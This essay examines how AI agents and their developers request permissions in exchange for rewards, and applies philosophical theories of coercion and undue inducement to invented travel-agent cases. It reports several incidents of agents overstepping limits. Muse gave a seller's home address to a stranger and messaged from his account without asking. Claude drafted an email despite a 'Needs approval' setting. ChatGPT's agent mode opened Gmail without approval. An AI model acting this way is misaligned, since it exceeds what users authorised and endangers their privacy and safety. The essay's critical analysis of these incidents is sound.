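# AI agents that offer incentives for permissions, and when consent becomes coerced

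## What does an AI agent ask for, and what does it offer in return?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on a user's behalf through tools, accounts or a computer. An ordinary chatbot stops after writing a reply, but an agent takes a step (such as searching a mailbox), reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or gets stuck. It sometimes keeps working long after the user has closed the app. It can do little without permission, meaning the user's authorisation to read certain data, use a certain tool or act without asking. Agents therefore ask for permissions often, and they or the companies that make them may offer something in return, such as a finished task or a lower price.

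Many of these exchanges are ordinary trades. Others may distort the user's judgement of a risk, or leave the user so little choice that they have not really consented. Philosophers of coercion, and ethicists studying how much to pay volunteers in medical trials, debated where to draw these lines long before AI agents existed.

### Data, access and freedom to act

Agents ask for data, for access to accounts and tools, and for freedom to act without checking first. Data means content, such as the receipts in a mailbox, the appointments in a calendar, and the user's conversations with the agent, which its developer may want for training the next model. Access means a connection to a service, and it comes in degrees. An agent with read access to a mailbox can search it, while an agent with write access can also send mail in the user's name. Freedom to act means the agent can use the access it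 already has without stopping to check with the user.

Software usually has separate settings for connecting an app, controlling what the agent may do with it, and allowing data to be used for model training, although one click on "connect" can seem to settle all three. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission level does not disconnect the app, and the controls for model training are separate. A user who sets ChatGPT to ask every time limits its freedom to act but does not change the connection or the training setting.

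OpenAI's levels run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which the company marks as carrying elevated risk. The levels in between let the agent read or take low-risk actions without asking. Some approval requests also include an "Always allow" button, which grants a standing permission, one that covers future actions without a new request. Anthropic has similar levels for the version of its model Claude that works inside the Chrome browser. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, an automatic mode in which Claude reviews its own actions for safety and interrupts the user only when needed, and a mode that skips all approvals. Users can also approve a single action on a website or always allow actions there. Even under "always allow", Claude must ask again before it downloads a file or types sensitive information into a page, and it may not make purchases at all.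 The automatic mode uses more of the customer's usage allowance than the other two because the safety review takes extra computation. Someone who finds manual approval tedious and wants to conserve their allowance has a small reason to pick the mode that skips all approvals.

The most widely discussed product of late 2026 is Muse, a personal agent that Meta (2026) launched in September for people with no technical experience. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate a price and pay. It runs on a cloud computer reserved for one user, alongside a separate agent called the Sentinel. The Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. Muse has a free version and paid versions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Meta expects the free version to be enough for most people.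 OpenAI has a rival line of "always on" agents called dots, and Elon Musk's X has been testing one called Grok Bot since August.

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, shows what a standing permission can do, through a case that occurred within weeks of the Muse launch. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had struck a deal, agreed to a pickup, given the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent a message from Robb's account to say that he was there. Robb later learned that Muse had been able to share the address because of the "always allow" permissions he granted when he first let it into his Marketplace profile, which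 contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

That assumption was reasonable. Meta's launch statement promises that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and most people would consider sharing a home address just as sensitive. But Meta also built Muse to let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them, partly because, as its executives told Axios, people who must approve every small action start to approve by reflex. Muse treated giving a home address to a stranger as something it could do without asking.

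### Valid consent

Robb pressed the button, which is all the software requires for consent. Ethically, consent is valid only if the person giving it is competent and the consent is informed and voluntary enough to make the permitted act rightful. For example, a stranger who reads someone's letters wrongs them, but a secretary who has their valid consent does not.

Competence is the ability to understand and weigh the decision, which a small child lacks and an adult can temporarily lose through illness. Information means that the person knows which data they are giving access to, for what purpose and for how long, who will see it, and what happens if they refuse. Voluntariness means that the decision is the person's own and that nobody extracted it by threats or trickery. No real decision is perfectly informed or free of all pressure, so each condition only has to be met well enough to pass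 a threshold. Most disputes about incentives are about where that threshold lies for voluntariness.

Robb's consent was poorly informed. Given his job, he is more competent than most users, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone pressured him. From the label "always allow", he could tell how long the permission would last but very little about what it covered. This is a single case, told mostly by Robb himself, but if a professional reviewer misread the button, plenty of other people will too.

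Two further features of agents make the information condition harder to meet. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent given a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can disconnect the account later but cannot take back what the agent has already seen, so the permission is less reversible than it looks on the settings page. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it. The user's consent, even if valid for their own information, does not cover what these people sent.

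### How agents put the question

Whether people can meet the information condition depends a good deal on the system that requests their permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines these systems in research proposals and in commercial products.

One review examined 30 proposals from 2024 to 2026 and kept the 21 that described a concrete system in which individual users, and not only the developer, can set an agent's permissions. It classified how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules. Twelve of the systems try to save the user effort. Some let people write a policy in plain English, and others have an AI predict the policy from the task. Eleven give the rules a formal mathematical basis. Twelve enforce them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer, either through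 ordinary code or by asking the user. No system combines all three features. Only six clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission after granting it, which is surprising because theories of consent put so much weight on the freedom to withdraw.

Michael and Roesner tested five agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), Codex (OpenAI's), and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They opened fresh accounts and gave each agent limited access where possible, such as to a Gmail account made for the test. They then assigned tasks under every available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether it was gone.

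The products clustered at two extremes. Four of the five relied at least some of the time on frequent prompts, which give users control but constantly interrupt them. When they did not prompt, they tended to use automatic review by a language model, which users could hardly see or steer. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controls, and it opened Gmail without approval, although chat mode needed approval to do so. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was on, and in the browser log, the action was tagged as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They also found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old Claude Cowork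 session. Codex did better because its automatic review is off by default and users who turn it on can turn it off again, though only for all tools at once.

Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but OpenAI now lists several. Users still face a trade-off between being interrupted and granting standing permission, and this creates an incentive. If an agent interrupts every few minutes, choosing "always allow" brings the benefit of stopping the interruptions, even if nobody advertises it. The developer decides how often the agent interrupts, and so also how attractive the standing permission looks.

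### Who stands behind a request

A request for access to a user's mailbox usually appears in a single chat window, but several parties may have contributed to it. The model writes the wording when the request comes up in conversation. The developer decides which permissions exist, writes the fixed approval prompts and chooses the default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. The operating system controls access to the disk and notifications and shows its own dialogs.

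The model, its developer and the maker of the operating system have different interests. A model gets no obvious benefit from access to a mailbox once the task is over, so if it tends to ask for more than it needs, the most likely explanation is its training. An agent that can see more usually does better work, which helps the user and keeps customers for the developer. But the developer also has interests the user may not share. Muse has no advertising, and Meta says that Muse does not pass conversations or the data on the user's cloud computer to its advertising systems. But Axios also reported that Meta is looking for ways to earn money from commerce, and that it may use people's queries to its models unless they turn that off. The maker of an operating system gains little when someone else's agent reads a customer's messages, and loses a lot if customers stop trusting the device. That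 fits with Apple's announcement in October of new controls on what agents can reach on a Mac, though Apple also has a competing interest because it makes its own assistant, Siri.

These layers can make it unclear who granted which permissions. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson said this could happen only if the user had enabled both Apple's Full Disk Access setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he granted neither.

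Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, expect this sort of confusion to spread. Drawing on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, they describe agents assembled from a base model, plugins, stored memories and sub-agents that different contributors wrote or run, which makes it hard to tell who controlled a given decision. Research on permissions has mostly overlooked the agent's own provider, the party with the clearest commercial interest. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only one treats the provider as a possible threat to the user.

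### What the user gets back

In return for access, an agent can save its user a considerable amount of money. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (December 2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who connected his inbox to Muse so that it could clear out old mail. Muse found a receipt for two dress shirts at about $70 and a later advertisement from the same store for the same shirts at a lower price, and it suggested that Lindsey ask for the difference. When the store refused, Muse proposed wording to request a one-time courtesy exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He later used Muse to cancel one subscription and haggle over another, which saved him about $500 a year.

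NPR's larger point was that users get this help by giving Muse access to their data. The free version works better the more it can see, and users can go on from the inbox to the calendar, the spending record and the bank account. Lindsey connected a credit card but not his bank, and he already kept bank business in a separate email account. Others are less selective or have less to hide. By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first month and a half. Users bear some of the risk. Wells Fargo now tells customers who give an agent their login that they alone are responsible for what it does.

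Lindsey's refund is a case of necessary access, meaning access the agent needs to do the task the user asked for. He had asked for a clear-out and the refund was a bonus, but both required access to the inbox. The $54 came from reading the mail, and no one added it to make the request more tempting.

An attached reward, by contrast, is a benefit given in return for access that is not needed to produce it. Meta offers programmers a clear example. Meta's *Models* lists the same version of its Muse Spark model twice. On the Standard tier, Meta does not train on the customer's prompts and the model's answers, and on the Contributor tier it may. Meta's *Muse Spark* gives the standard prices per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers are billed) as $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. Contributors pay $0.10 and $0.20, a discount of about 92 per cent on input and 95 per cent on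 output. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) reported that the discount also applies to Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, with a cap on how fast contributors may send requests. Since the model is the same on both tiers, it does not need permission to train on the customer's data to produce the answers. The customer gives that permission in exchange for the lower price. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders choose this option, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

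OpenAI runs a milder scheme. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations that share their traffic get free daily use, up to a million tokens on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. Sharing is off by default, and only the owner of the organisation's account can turn it on. The owner can turn it off at any time. Both offers set out their terms side by side in writing, and both are aimed at professional buyers of computing. They show how large an attached reward can get, but they are a poor guide to what happens when an agent makes such an offer to a tired person mid-conversation.

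A withheld service is a function that could work without the access but that the developer refuses or worsens until the user grants it. It can look the same as necessary access, because in both cases the user reads that the feature needs the mailbox. The difference is in how the feature is built, which the developer also decides. For example, a refund search could run on a handful of forwarded receipts, but the developer might build it to run only on a full mailbox connection. The security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its present task needs, suggests that the full connection is unnecessary because the search needs only the receipts. MiniScope, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, computes the smallest sufficient set of privileges. Few users have such a tool, so in practice they have to rely on what the developer tells them.

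### One request in five versions

These distinctions are easier to see in an invented example, in which an AI travel agent finds flights, books them and chases refunds for its user. The agent asks to read the user's mailbox in every version of the example except the fourth, where it asks for permission to make payments.

1. The user wants to know whether any airline owes them money for a cancelled flight. The receipts and cancellation notices exist only in the mailbox, so the refund search cannot run without them. This is necessary access, at least as far as the airlines' messages go.

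2. The developer gives a free month's subscription to anyone who connects a mailbox. Flight search and booking work the same with or without the connection, so the month is an attached reward.

3. Flight booking has always worked without the mailbox. After an update it stops, and the agent explains that it will work again once the user connects one. Nothing about booking a flight has changed, which makes this a withheld service. The user who refuses is worse off than last week, though no worse off than somebody who never installed the app, and a good deal turns on which of those comparisons is the right one.

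4. The user is halfway through a booking and the fare will expire in a few minutes. The agent asks for standing permission to pay, for this ticket and for whatever it books later. It does need authority to buy this ticket. It does not need authority over the next one, and the user has no time to think about the difference. The deadline may be perfectly real, and the airline's doing.

5. The user declines to connect the mailbox. The agent accepts the answer and does its work properly, then asks again in the next session, and in every session after that. It offers no reward and takes nothing away. Refusing costs a few seconds each time, and agreeing once would end the requests.

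## Can an offer be coercive, or only a threat?

A contract signed at gunpoint does not bind the signer, and a patient who agrees to surgery under threat has not given anyone the right to operate. If an agent coerced a user into granting access to a mailbox, the user's click on "allow" would likewise not be valid permission to read the mail. But agents seldom threaten people. They and their developers mostly make offers, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether an offer can coerce.

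### Nozick's test

Much of that argument goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Earlier thinkers, from Thomas Aquinas to Immanuel Kant, had mostly associated coercion with force and punishment, and above all with the state. Nozick set direct force aside and looked at proposals, in which one person tells another what will follow if they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists six conditions in his analysis, which are easiest to follow with a highwayman who wants a traveller's purse:

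1. The highwayman aims to get the traveller to hand over the purse.
2. He communicates a claim to the traveller.
3. The claim is that if the traveller keeps the purse, the highwayman will do something, such as shoot, that makes keeping it less attractive than giving it up.
4. The traveller finds the claim credible.
5. The traveller hands over the purse.
6. Part of the traveller's reason is to make the shooting less likely.

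Under the fifth condition, a failed attempt at coercion does not count as coercion. If a user refuses an agent's demand and installs a rival app, the agent has not coerced them, however hard it pressed. Some later writers drop this condition, with some justification, because whether someone gives in can depend only on their mood that day.

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because offers can meet it too. A travel company that will provide a holiday only if the customer pays has also announced a consequence that makes not paying less attractive. Any offer can be phrased as a threat in this way. Nozick therefore compared the proposal with a baseline, which he called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient wants less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A traveller who refuses to give a highwayman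 his purse gets shot, whereas people normally keep their purses and live, so the highwayman is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the company is making an offer.

The baseline also explains why threats make a choice less voluntary and offers usually don't. According to Jonathan Pugh's *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, Nozick thought that a rational person would willingly receive an offer, since they can turn it down and be where they were before, but would not willingly meet the highwayman. Nozick concluded that a person who acts on a threat does not choose fully voluntarily, because they never wanted to be in that situation.

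### Two meanings of "expected"

An expected course of events can be the one that people predict or the one that morality requires. These are usually the same: people predict that strangers won't shoot them, and morality requires strangers not to. Nozick noticed that the two sometimes differ.

In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer if we compare it with what the slave can predict, since it improves on another beating, but a threat if we compare it with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Most people feel that the owner is coercing the slave, which favours using morality as the baseline.

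A case about a drug dealer supports judging a proposal against what would be expected to happen, rather than against what morality requires. The dealer regularly sells an addict a dose for $20, and one day he demands some disagreeable task as well. If morality requires him not to sell the drug at all, then by that standard he is making an offer, because the addict had no claim to a dose. But the addict was counting on a dose for $20, and Nozick suggested that the dealer is making a threat.

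His solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events and the addict prefers the predicted one, so both proposals count as threats. This matches intuition in both cases, but relying on preferences is awkward. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. But if they always mattered, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a power company that disconnects customers for not paying would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

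### Wertheimer's two conditions

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard work, used the moral baseline throughout. On his view, a proposal is coercive only if it meets two conditions. First, the proposer must intend, if the recipient refuses, to leave them worse off than they have a right to be, by violating their rights or failing in a duty to them. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable alternative but to accept.

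A patient with acute appendicitis may have no more real choice than the highwayman's victim. But a surgeon who says that the patient will probably die without an operation does not propose to violate anyone's rights, so the patient's consent is valid. *Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) illustrates the importance of rights with two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over an urgently needed medicine unless the customer pays $50. One runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and wants a bribe. Customers face the same choice at both counters, but only those who paid the bribe can demand their money back on the grounds of coercion.

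The condition about alternatives rules out cases in which giving in would be an overreaction. If someone threatens to trample a neighbour's flowers unless the neighbour commits a murder, carrying out the threat would violate the neighbour's rights, but the neighbour can't plead coercion if he commits the murder.

If Wertheimer is right, a genuine offer never coerces, however badly the recipient needs it, because withholding a benefit they had no right to doesn't wrong them. Critics object that this makes coercion depend on who has a right to what. Kiener, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Coercion*, notes that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, even though the officer is in the right. Serena Olsaretti similarly argues that a justly convicted prisoner is not in prison voluntarily, even if the state is entitled to hold them there.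 Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) objects that people who argue about whether capitalism coerces workers believe they are arguing about freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman doubts that anyone would then still care whether it is coercive.

### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman kept the predicted baseline and accepted that the slave owner is making an offer. He argued that the offer is coercive because the slave would much rather be in a different starting position, free and unbeaten, and the owner is actively preventing that. The better position has to be feasible, since failing to give a worker something technologically or economically impossible is not coercion.

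Zimmerman's best example has two factories on an island, both with terrible jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a job. The man will starve without work. The owner of the other factory had no part in the kidnapping, but sees the man's plight and makes the same offer. Zimmerman held that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive. The other owner may be exploiting the man, but did not take away his freedom to look for better work.

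A person can take away someone's better options by less obvious means than kidnapping. If someone removes a non-swimmer's life jacket before a boat trip and later offers to rescue him for his life savings, the offer is coercive even if the rescuer didn't push him into the water. Intention may matter too. Zimmerman imagined two prosecutors. One brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it and only afterwards thinks of offering a plea bargain. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Both put the defendant in a bad position, but Zimmerman's intuition was that only the second makes a coercive offer.

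This account depends on what "prevents" means. Lawrence Alexander objected, as Scott Anderson recounts in an encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, that a factory owner could always give the workers the whole factory. They would prefer that, and the owner prevents it, so practically every wage offer would count as coercive. Zimmerman distinguished between actively blocking people and merely not giving them what they need, but that line is hard to draw for anything the owner controls. It is also possible that only the kidnapping is coercive, and the job offer is just how the kidnapper profits from it.

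Joel Feinberg dropped the requirement that the offerer cause the problem. In his best-known example, a millionaire offers to pay for surgery that will save a child's life if the child's mother becomes his mistress. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the mother poor, but his offer is as hard for her to refuse as a gunman's threat. Feinberg considered it coercive because it leaves her with only one way to avoid something intolerable, that way is repugnant, and the millionaire intends the offer to have this effect.

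Feinberg distinguished coercive offers from mere enticement, where refusing only means missing out on something good. In a coercive offer, at least one of the alternatives is a very great evil, and what the recipient must give in return is out of proportion to what they get. Because he measured pressure largely by how the recipient feels it, his account has some odd results. For example, the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone terrified of being touched.

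Many real proposals contain both a threat and an offer. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, coined the word "throffer" for these in the 1970s. His example was a person who offers someone money to commit a murder and threatens to kill them if they refuse. Steiner thought neither part takes away liberty, since both only change how attractive the options are. On the baseline test, however, throffers count as threats because refusing leaves the recipient worse off than normal, and the promised reward doesn't change that. An AI developer would be making a throffer if it told users that connecting a mailbox earns a free month and that refusing will disable flight booking. Whether this is coercive depends on what happens to people who refuse, regardless of the free month.

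### The coercer's power

Most of these theories focus mainly on the person receiving the threat or offer. They consider how bad that person's options are, what baseline the options are compared with, and how much pressure they create. Anderson called such accounts "coercee-focused" in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010) sets out his alternative, which treats coercion as the use of an ability to enforce decisions about what someone else will do. The central examples are force, violence, and threats of either. A coercer either creates an imbalance of power, for instance by picking up a gun, or uses one that already exists, as a police officer does.

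Anderson's account explains why criminal law is coercive even when nobody can point to a particular crime it stopped, and it needs no baseline. It also implies that fewer acts by software companies are coercive. A developer can withdraw a feature, but it can't physically force the user to comply. The developer comes closer to Anderson's examples if its agent holds the user's passwords, files and payment cards and can lock the user out of them.

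Joan McGregor also focused on power but was more willing to find coercion in markets. She thought a stronger party can use its superior bargaining power to coerce a weaker party that depends on it, if the stronger party can influence whether something seriously bad happens to the weaker one. A travel app rarely has that kind of power over people, but an agent that manages someone's medical appointments might.

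### Can payment coerce?

Medical researchers often pay volunteers, and the committees that review their studies worry about it. Emily Largent and colleagues surveyed committee members, researchers and others, and 65 per cent agreed that payment is coercive if it gets people to take part when they otherwise would not. Most philosophers reject this view. *Payment in challenge studies* (2020), a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, gives the standard reply that a payment adds an option without removing the option of declining.

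In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), Millum and Garnett try to explain why so many people disagree with the philosophers. They accept Wertheimer's analysis of coercion that undermines consent, but argue that people also use the word for a second thing, which Millum and Garnett call coercion as subjection. It has three conditions. First, the person acts because it is their only way to avoid something they consider unacceptably bad. Second, someone else got them to act by helping to make this true, which an offer can be enough to do. Third, that other party has purposes the person doesn't share.

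Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug in a region where most people live on less than a dollar a day, and pays participants $100. A father who enrols to feed his children has no acceptable alternative, enrolling is a way out of poverty only because of the offer, and he has no interest in the company's drug. The company therefore coerces him in the sense of subjection. His consent is still valid, because the researchers didn't owe him the $100, and he is probably better off overall. But he has lost some independence, because he had to serve someone else's purposes to escape hardship.

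A study that pays American students $5,000 to catch influenza usually doesn't coerce them in either sense, because for most of them the alternative is more debt or a job they would rather not do. A trial also doesn't coerce dying patients who join to help find a cure, because they share the researchers' purpose. Whether a payment is coercive depends on how bad it would be to refuse, and the size of the payment matters less than committees tend to think. Someone desperate enough to do dangerous work for a dollar is just as subject to the employer's will as someone who would do it only for a hundred. Millum and Garnett even recommend larger payments in some cases, to compensate people for the loss of independence.

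Millum and Garnett replied to other philosophers' objections in their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2020). Anderson thought that their wider concept makes coercion less morally serious. Alex John London asked why, if subjection compromises a person's autonomy, it doesn't also invalidate their consent. Millum and Garnett answered with the example of a study that gives free HIV treatment to people who can't get it elsewhere, in exchange for samples and data. Some participants may have little interest in the research and no other way to stay alive. If subjection always invalidated consent, it would be wrong to run the study, which is hard to believe. They conceded that some extreme cases of subjection may invalidate consent, but didn't say where those cases begin.

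### Coercive offers and valid consent

Whether a proposal is coercive and whether the resulting consent is valid are separate questions. Pugh found that people treated them as one in a debate about offering sex offenders earlier release if they agree to chemical castration. Opponents argued that a prisoner's options are so poor that the offer coerces him, and assumed that this made his consent invalid. By the same reasoning, nobody with a deadly illness could consent to treatment. In a later exchange, John McMillan argued that the offer could be coercive, and Wertheimer and Franklin Miller replied that no offer ever is. Yet both sides thought the prisoner could give valid consent.

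For Wertheimer, the relevant kind of coercion invalidates consent by definition, and Pugh reads Zimmerman as holding the same about coercive offers. Feinberg's answer depends on who created the problem. He thought the mother in his example gives valid consent to the millionaire because the millionaire only took advantage of circumstances he had not created. If the millionaire had deliberately caused them, Feinberg thought her consent would almost always be invalid. Pugh points out that Feinberg never explains why who created the problem should matter so much to consent when it doesn't matter to coercion.

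The distinction is useful for AI agents because a permission can be valid even if the developer behaved badly in getting it. Kiener observes that a threat to break somebody's window is wrong, but may not be serious enough to invalidate their consent, since they could refuse and claim compensation.

### The theories applied to the travel agent

The table applies each account to the invented AI travel agent's five requests. For the expiring fare, it assumes the agent offers no way to approve only that ticket.

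| Account | Refund search needs the mailbox | Free month for connecting the mailbox | Booking stops until the user connects | Standing payment permission as a fare expires | Same request in every session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | No | No | Yes, if the loss is considerable, because users expected booking to continue | Yes, if the user expected to approve one ticket and losing it matters | No |
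| Wertheimer | No | No | Only if the developer owes users the feature and they can't reasonably book elsewhere | Only if the developer owes the user the booking and there is no time to buy elsewhere | No |
| Zimmerman | No | No | Only if the developer is blocking a much better option, probably in order to get the mailbox | Only if the developer caused the squeeze | No |
| Feinberg | No | No | Only if losing the feature would be a very great evil | Only if missing the flight would be | No |
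| Anderson | No | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Millum and Garnett (subjection) | No | No | Only if the user sees no acceptable alternative | Only if the user sees no acceptable alternative, and only for later purchases | No |

The theories agree that the free month is not coercive, because a user who turns it down is no worse off than before. The same is true of a free year, although the larger offer might lead people to misjudge the risk, which is a separate concern. The theories also agree that the refund search is not coercive, as long as it really needs access to the mailbox. The repeated requests are so easy to refuse that they resemble Zimmerman's example of a robber who threatens to tie his victim's shoelaces together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes "wheedling" from coercion at the outset. Nagging may still be harmful, but its effects involve habit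 and fatigue, which theories of coercion were not built to explain.

The effect of the expiring fare on consent depends largely on why the user is travelling and who created the time pressure. For Feinberg, the fare could put coercive pressure on a woman trying to reach her dying father but not on someone planning a beach weekend, even if the airline set the deadline. Her consent would normally still be valid, since the agent didn't cause her hurry. But if the developer built the agent to hold back its request until the last few minutes, the developer helped create her predicament, and the case for calling her consent invalid is much stronger.

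Garnett's example helps separate the ticket from the standing permission. Someone in terrible pain accepts a pill from a person who wants both to relieve the pain and to test a new drug. They share the first purpose but not the second, so the patient is subject to the other person's will only with respect to the test. Similarly, the traveller and the developer both want the agent to buy this ticket, but only the developer wants authority over future purchases. The developer could remove the problem by asking for permission to make a single payment.

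### When a free feature stops working

The theories differ most on the booking feature, which didn't need access to the mailbox until an update. Existing users expected it to keep working that way, so by Nozick's predicted baseline the developer is making a threat. The drug dealer likewise supplies his customer regularly on familiar terms and then demands something extra.

Harry Frankfurt objected that if the old terms always set the baseline, any shop that raises its prices is threatening its customers. Zimmerman agreed that a price rise is merely unattractive if customers can get a better deal elsewhere. He suggested that the right comparison is sometimes with what people could do for themselves if nobody had made the proposal. A traveller who rejects the developer's new terms can book on the airline's website, just like someone who never installed the app. By that comparison, the developer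 has merely made a worse offer than before.

Users' expectations alone can't set the baseline either, because a developer can lower them on purpose. Daniel Lyons described a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one by one in exchange for unpleasant tasks. A developer could do something similar on a small scale by making booking slow and unreliable in March, then offering in June to fix it for anyone who connects a mailbox. By June, users expect a bad app, so the proposal looks like an improvement even though the developer caused the problem.

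So it matters that the developer removed the feature, but how much depends on whether the developer took something away or stopped giving something. If each booking ran on the developer's servers and cost it money, then by ending the free service the developer looks like it stopped giving something. If booking ran entirely on the user's phone and the update disabled it, the developer came closer to taking something away. Zimmerman was unsure about a similar case, in which a man steals one of a rich owner's many cars and relies on it for years. The owner then takes it back and offers to return it if the man does a disagreeable task. App users are in a better moral position than the thief because the developer invited them to use what they came to rely on.

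The developer's reason also matters. An airline may have closed the connection that booking depended on, leaving confirmation emails as the only way to complete a purchase. Booking then requires mailbox access, and the developer resembles the prosecutor who had good evidence for the charge. If the developer switched off a working feature because it wanted people's mail, it resembles the prosecutor who was bluffing.

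For Wertheimer, the answer depends on what the developer owes the user. Someone who paid for a year of flight booking has a claim to it, while a user of a free app whose terms allow changes probably doesn't. But breaking a promise is not always coercion. Garnett imagines a corrupt customs officer who demands a $100 bribe from a rich traveller and threatens to seize his necktie, which would cost $110 to replace, if he refuses. The officer wrongs him, but the traveller could easily refuse and buy another tie. A subscriber who can book the same flight on another site is in a similar position.

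Blackmail complicates this reliance on rights. A blackmailer who threatens to report a real crime is threatening to do something legitimate, yet most people think blackmail is coercive. Some theorists, Kiener reports, explain this by saying that the blackmailer has improperly tied a legitimate act to an unrelated demand. By the same reasoning, the developer may be free to end the booking feature and free to ask for mailbox access, yet still do wrong by making one a condition of the other. This argument is appealing, but it needs an explanation of why it is improper to require mailbox access in exchange for a feature when shops can properly require money in exchange for goods.

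For most users, then, the update is a threat relative to what they expected and a shabby way to treat them, but it does not invalidate their consent, because they can book elsewhere in a few minutes. The case is different for somebody who already has a ticket in the app, needs to change it before a flight the next morning and can do so only through the agent. The developer took on that booking and has now made the traveller's access to it depend on an unrelated permission. If missing the flight would be serious, both Wertheimer's and Zimmerman's conditions are met, and Feinberg would have good reason to call the consent invalid. A person who installs the app the next day may see the same request and not have this complaint. The developer could avoid the worst of the problem by letting existing customers manage or move their bookings without connecting anything.

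## When does an attractive reward spoil consent?

A free month in return for a mailbox connection doesn't coerce users, but it could still undermine their consent. A sufficiently attractive reward may stop people from thinking about what they are giving up, so they accept something they would otherwise sensibly refuse. Bioethicists call this undue inducement, or undue influence, and have argued about it for decades because medical researchers often pay people to take risks. Wertheimer (2014), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, discusses the yellow fever experiments that the army surgeon Walter Reed ran in Cuba in 1900. Volunteers got $100 in gold for letting Reed's team expose them to the disease and another $100 if they caught it, payable to their families if they died.

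### Belmont and the Common Rule

The *Belmont Report*, a statement of research ethics that a US government commission published in 1979, distinguishes coercion from undue influence. Coercion is "an overt threat of harm" that one person intentionally makes to another to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs through an offer of an excessive, "inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires investigators to seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence".

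Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012) point out in *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* that the Common Rule defines neither coercion nor undue influence. Belmont's definition of undue influence leaves open how large a reward must be to count as excessive. That decision falls to ethics boards, the committees that must approve a study before it recruits anyone. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule did not clarify the guidance on payment.

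In 2010, Largent and colleagues surveyed 610 ethics board members, administrators and researchers, about 44 per cent of those they could reach, on how they understood these rules. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that a payment is an undue influence if it distorts a person's evaluation of risks and benefits. But 81 per cent also agreed that a payment is an undue influence if it merely gets people to take part when they otherwise would not. By that second standard, most wages would count as undue influence. Largent and colleagues doubted that their respondents would apply it to a bioethicist who gives a talk only because the organisers offer $1,000.

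The answers about coercion were even less consistent. Although 91 per cent tied coercion to a threat of harm, as Belmont does, 82 per cent said a payment coerces people if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. The survey then described Mary, who has lost her job and joins a malaria vaccine study because she feels she has "no reasonable alternative". Only 24 per cent thought she was coerced, though 64 per cent thought she was unduly influenced. Many respondents seem to have used both terms to express a general unease about money. While 94 per cent would pay healthy volunteers for their time and inconvenience, only 58 per cent would offer money as an incentive. Largent and colleagues suspected that people hold research to a special standard because they think volunteers should act from altruism, but the survey didn't test this.

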